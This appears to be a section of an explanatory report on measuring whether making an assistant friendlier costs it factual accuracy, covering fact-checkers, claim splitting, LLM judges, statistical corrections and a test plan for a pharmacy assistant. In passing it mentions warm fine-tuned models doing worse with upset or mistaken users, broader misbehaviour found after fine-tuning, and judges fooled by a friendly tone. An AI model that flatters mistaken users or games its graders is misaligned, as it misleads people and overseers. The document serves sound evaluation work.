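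## Which measurements should replace similarity scores, and how far can they be trusted?

A non-inferiority test can only detect losses that affect its score. To certify that making an assistant friendlier has not made it less accurate, a developer needs a score that falls when the assistant makes more factual errors but stays the same when only its tone changes. No automatic measurement does this perfectly, but four kinds come closer than similarity scores.

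| Measurement | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment-based checker | A source passage and a claim | Supported or unsupported, often with a probability |
| Claim splitting | A whole answer, plus a source or a search engine | The share of its claims that the evidence supports |
| Closed-book questions | Questions with known short answers | Right, wrong or declined |
| LLM judge | A question, an answer and grading rules (a rubric), sometimes with a reference | A grade, usually with a reason |

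### Checking a claim against its source

AlignScore is an entailment-based checker. MiniCheck, a newer family of small models, does the same job after training largely on synthetic examples. Researchers compare such checkers on LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets of claims with human labels. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the test covers only support by the given documents, not whether a model knows facts by itself. Its measure is

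balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

so guessing scores 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a MiniCheck model at 77.4% and GPT-4o at 75.9%. By November 2026 the best systems had reached only about 79.5%, as Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore*. One of those systems is their own product, which combines three models from other companies.

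Two of those three models, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. They did worst on news summaries, many of which were right except for one detail. One of the models caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while the full system, which checks each sentence separately, caught 33. Errors in a single detail also matter to a pharmacy, since one wrong dosage can make an otherwise accurate answer dangerous.

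Some of the apparent mistakes are faults in the test data. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that about 9% were ambiguous and nearly 7% had the wrong label. After the data was cleaned, MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth among nine models. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used cleaned data for a wider comparison. Averaging the F1 for supported and unsupported claims, AlignScore scored 75.6, MiniCheck 80.7, GPT-5.2 86.1 and the paper's own small model 86.4. These figures may overstate how well language models perform, because Seo and colleagues inspected only examples where at least one of four language models disagreed with the original label. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with would have stayed in.

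Even the weaker checkers respond to errors far more strongly than similarity metrics do. At the rates Hobbs and Hinson found, a claim's chance of acceptance falls by 0.56, from 0.89 to 0.33, when it goes from supported to unsupported. By contrast, the wrong year in the pool sentence lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.09, and negating the sentence about the grants programme lowered its cosine similarity by 0.02. If fine-tuning made another 7.4% of claims wrong (the average rise in errors in the warmth experiment), the checker's score would fall by about 4 points. A new style could hide that loss only if it raised the checker's acceptance rate by the same amount.

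Style can still have some effect on factuality scores. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) shows that adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" can raise AlignScore and MiniCheck scores. Conversational models often produce empty phrases too, so a developer should test whether tone alone changes the checker's results.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A checker that reads a long answer as a whole can easily miss one false detail. FActScore, designed for biographies, therefore splits a text into single facts and checks each one. VeriScore extends the idea to other subjects. It extracts the verifiable claims, looks each one up with a search engine and judges whether the results support it. If S of T claims are supported, precision is S/T. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of correct claims expected for that kind of question. *Only Say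 What You Know* (2026) describes precision as a measure of factuality and recall as a measure of helpfulness.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to compare five ways of training a model to be more factual, and also tested VeriScore itself. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%. Where the two labellers had agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. So its typical error is to reject a true claim because the search didn't find support for it.

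Fact-checking results depend heavily on the evidence used. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), language models judged claims 14 to 22 points more accurately when given the right evidence instead of search results. A pharmacy that has the medicine leaflet should therefore give it to the checker.

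Splitting responses into claims also adds problems. Two VeriScore runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. VeriScore also credits true claims that are irrelevant to the question. One of the five training methods produced answers so short that they averaged 0.1 claims. Its precision on general instructions was 0.10 if answers without claims counted as zero and 0.78 if they were left out, so precision means little without the claim count. Amatya and colleagues warn that "these scores alone should not certify a system's factual reliability."

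Accuracy averaged over all claims can also be misleading. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six language models on 1,913 claims from Japanese answers. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side remarks, a difference that overall scores don't show.

Claim splitting tracked planted errors closely in one test. For *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues paraphrased the long reference answers to 100 questions, then damaged each paraphrase in four steps. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence moves from July to August 1776, then to 1781, and by the last step the colonies are escaping Spanish rule. A good metric's score should fall at each step, giving a Kendall's τ of −1 between damage and score. RAGAS, a software package that splits both the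 answer and the reference into claims, reached −0.95 with GPT-4o-mini. A cheaper version, which uses an open model for the splitting and a small entailment model for the comparison, reached −0.94 to −0.96. Six open-weight models acting as judges reached only −0.70 to −0.86.

Like the planted-error tests of He and colleagues, in which most similarity metrics also did well, this test didn't require a metric to separate errors from style. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test changes that leave the facts unchanged. Their judges were fairly small models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for the best judges available now.

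### Closed-book questions and declined answers

If a question has one short, known answer, a response can be graded without splitting it up or searching for evidence. SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, sorts answers into right, wrong and not attempted. Amatya and colleagues gave 1,000 of its questions to Llama 3.1 8B before and after each kind of factuality training. Here are the results for the original model and three of the five trained versions. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other figures they report.

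| Version | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0% | 95.1% |

FactGRPO has the highest accuracy, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers as the original. Accuracy on attempted questions can hide a drop in right answers. It rose from 18.1% to 21.5% with FLAME, which declined more often and gave slightly fewer right answers overall. A developer should report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, and decide in advance how much worse a wrong answer is than a declined one.

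Grading is reliable only if the questions leave little room for interpretation. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite longer answers, replacing the GPT-4o grader with another language model changed up to a third of the labels. Closed-book tests also cover only what the questions ask, so a model can pass them and still add false details to longer answers.

### LLM judges

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics – The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of hallucination metric on dialogue and question answering. GPT-4, used as a judge, had the highest average agreement with human labels, at 0.74. A method that turns the response into questions and checks the answers against the source averaged 0.68, BERTScore against the source averaged 0.65, and a trained consistency evaluator averaged 0.50, no better than chance. The averages mix two scales,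 so small differences between them mean little. Even GPT-4's agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 depending on the dataset.

The metrics also agreed little with one another. On two datasets, BERTScore and the consistency evaluator seemed to agree over 80% of the time, but only because both labelled every response a hallucination and most of the responses were hallucinations. A developer can catch this only by checking separately how many good answers a judge accepts and how many bad ones it rejects.

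Judges do worse when they have nothing to check an answer against. For *ReFACT* (2026), Wang, Preiß and colleagues took 1,001 science answers from Reddit and had a language model negate a statement or swap a term in each. People kept only the versions that were both plausible and wrong. Without a source or reference, GPT-4o recognized the faulty answers with an F1 of 0.67 when it judged answers one at a time, and 0.53 when it saw the true and false versions side by side. Its accuracy fell less, from 67% to 60%, and one smaller model became more accurate side by side, so the result doesn't show that direct comparison is always worse. Still, it is a reason not to simply ask a judge which of two models gave the more accurate answer. In a preliminary test for the same study, BERTScore gave scores above 0.85 to answers with inverted facts.

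GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, and cheaper judges may be good enough when they have a source to read. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight judges were statistically indistinguishable at deciding whether a source supported a claim. However, six language models had proposed the labels, and a person mainly corrected visible errors and settled disagreements, so mistakes the models shared could have survived. Judging overall preference remains harder. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers.

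### Correcting a judge with human labels

A judge with known error rates can still give a useful estimate. Let q₁ be its sensitivity, here the share of right answers it accepts, and q₀ its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If it accepts a share p of all answers, then

estimated accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends using a sample of answers that people have also graded to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. It gives a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both this sample and the test sample. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If it accepts 84% of the base model's answers, the estimated accuracy is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 90%.

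The table compares this base model with a fine-tuned model that is actually worse. In the last column, the judge accepts twice as many wrong answers because of the friendly tone.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned, same judge errors | Fine-tuned, judge swayed by tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| All answers the judge accepts | 84% | 80% | 85% |
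| Accuracy after correction with the base model's rates | 90% | 83% | 92% |

The correction turns an apparent loss of 4 points into the true loss of nearly 7 if the judge's error rates stay the same, but it makes the worse model look better if the tone changes those rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of right answers differs between the test set and the graded sample, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

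That condition can fail badly in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, where one model's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One judge's raw verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was nearly useless on the better model's answers, so no correction worked well. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and weakening the claim if the rates are poor or differ.

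A correction also needs many human labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge had the same 90% and 70% rates, estimating one model's accuracy with an interval 10 points wide took about 200 human-graded answers. By their variance formula, using this judge to rule out a two-point loss between two models that are about 90% accurate would take more than 8,000 labels per model, which is more work than grading the test answers by hand.

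Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. The judge grades a large set of answers, people grade a small random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

estimate = λ × (judge's average on the large set) + average of (human grade − λ × judge's grade) on the small set

Suppose the judge accepts 84% of 5,000 ungraded answers. On 300 graded answers, people accept 88% and the judge accepts 82%, so the judge is 6 points too strict. With λ = 1, the formula adds those 6 points to 84% and gives an estimate of 90%. With λ = 0, it ignores the judge and gives the human average, 88%. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, so a developer can choose the λ that gives the narrowest interval. The graded sample has to come from the model under test so that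 the correction accounts for a judge that favors one model's tone.

How many labels this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between human and judge grades. With L graded answers, U ungraded ones and the best λ, the estimate is as precise as one from

L / (1 − ρ² × U / (U + L))

human grades alone. A judge that agrees with people 68% of the time, on comparisons where either side is equally likely to win, has a ρ of about 0.37 and saves at most 13% of the labels. The method makes a poor judge harmless, but it can't make it very useful.

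### A test plan for the pharmacy assistant

Suppose the pharmacy has trained its assistant to sound conversational and chosen one version to test. It has fixed the margins below and will use questions that it did not use to train the assistant or choose the version. The plan uses a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power for each measurement.

The developer first tests short facts by having both models answer 1,550 questions whose answers are single values, such as a dosage or a closing time. With a two-point margin, this is enough questions if exactly one model is right on about 10% of them. A grader who can see the correct value needs perhaps 15 seconds per answer, so people can grade all 3,100 answers in 13 hours without a judge. The graders record declined answers separately.

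For longer answers, the developer first has a language model rewrite the base model's answers in the new conversational style, without changing their content, so that the two sets of answers being compared sound alike. Running the checker on the base answers before and after rewriting shows how much its verdicts depend on style. Rewriting can add errors, which would make the base model look worse and the fine-tuned model look safer. When graders find an error in a rewritten answer, they should check the original and ignore the error if it doesn't appear there.

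Both models get the relevant leaflet in the prompt. A checker splits each answer into claims and passes the answer if the leaflet supports all of them. If exactly one model passes on a fifth of the questions, testing against a five-point margin takes about 500 questions graded by people. The checker can reduce that number a little. If it accepts 89% of sound answers and rejects 67% of faulty ones, and its mistakes on the two models' answers are independent, the difference it finds between the models on each question has a correlation ρ of about 0.45 with the difference graders find. Grading 410 pairs by hand and another 2,500 with the checker is then about as precise as grading 500 by hand. Graders also note whether each answer covers what the caller asked, because a model could pass by saying very little.

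Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes to check a difficult example, so checking 820 answers by hand at that rate would take about 55 hours. Automatic checking is cheap. Si and colleagues paid $15.30 to check 1,200 claims with GPT-5.2 and about 10 cents with their own model. At four claims per answer, checking all 5,820 answers would cost about $300 with GPT-5.2 or $2 with their model.

Checking confidence requires no new labels, since people have already graded the short answers. The developer records whatever confidence the product will use and compares the two models' Brier scores, with a margin of 0.01. A sample of 1,550 questions is enough if the difference per question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The base model's confidence has to come from its original answers, because rewriting them can remove hedges.

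Some callers are upset or mistaken, and the warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues did worst with such users. The developer takes 400 of the short questions and adds to each a sentence in which the caller expresses sadness, then makes a second set the same way with a sentence expressing a false belief about the answer. Each set has a five-point margin, which allows for the two models differing on 15% of the questions.

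To test safety, both models answer 3,000 different harmful requests that resemble what callers might ask. They also answer 300 open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, to check for the broader misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues found. An LLM judge screens the replies, and people read everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. If the fine-tuned model has no failures on the harmful requests, its failure rate is below about 0.1%, assuming the judge misses nothing. If the judge catches only 90% of harmful replies, the bound rises to about 0.11%. To measure how many it catches, the judge can be tested on harmful replies from a copy of the model with deliberately weakened refusals.

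| Measurement | Questions | Margin | Answers people grade | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts | 1,550 | 2 points | 3,100 | 13 |
| Longer answers | 2,910 | 5 points | 820 | 55 |
| Confidence | the short facts again | 0.01 (Brier score) | none extra | 0 |
| Upset or mistaken callers | 800 | 5 points per set | 1,600 | 7 |
| Safety | 3,300 | 0.1% on harmful requests | about 400 | 7 |

Before trusting any result, the developer runs the same measurements on copies of the model damaged by about the size of each margin. The answers that graders review should also include some planted errors, without the graders being told which they are. The pharmacy releases the model as certified only if every upper bound is below its margin. If a result is too uncertain to tell, the developer needs more test questions.

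The grading takes about 80 hours, which costs just under $5,000 at $60 an hour. The developer would need nearly twice as many questions, and closer to 150 hours of grading, to give a sound model a good chance of passing every test at once. Writing 1,550 short questions at three minutes each takes another 78 hours, though the developer can reuse them for later versions as long as nobody trains on them or uses them to choose a version.

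### The job left for similarity

Because grading takes so much work, it makes sense to reject broken models early. The developer can use a similarity score to do this within minutes of each training run. The rewritten base answers make good references because the new tone then has little effect on the score. The developer also checks answer length and language. If the score drops sharply or comes close to the score for answers shuffled between questions, the developer holds the release until someone has read a sample of answers and found the cause.

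A normal similarity score should not count in the model's favour at any later stage, or justify a wider margin or a smaller safety test, because the most worrying losses (a wrong dosage, false confidence, a broken refusal) barely change it. The developer can set the alarm threshold using copies with crude faults, such as repetition or cut-off answers.

### What a small developer can afford

Many developers can't spend two weeks grading answers for every change of tone. A pharmacy, for example, may have only one pharmacist with an afternoon to spare. These developers will argue that a free similarity score is better than nothing, and it does sometimes catch a broken model that would otherwise have reached customers.

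A narrower certificate takes less work than a full one. With 250 short questions, a developer can test for a five-point loss in accuracy if the two models differ on 10% of them. Grading the 500 answers takes about two hours. Passing the test supports only the claim that accuracy on this kind of question has fallen by less than five points, but the test measures accuracy directly and could have shown the claim to be false. Ruling out a 0.1% rate of dangerous answers takes thousands of prompts, whoever does the testing. A developer who can't test that many can restrict what the assistant is allowed to answer, for instance by sending every question about dosages to the pharmacist.
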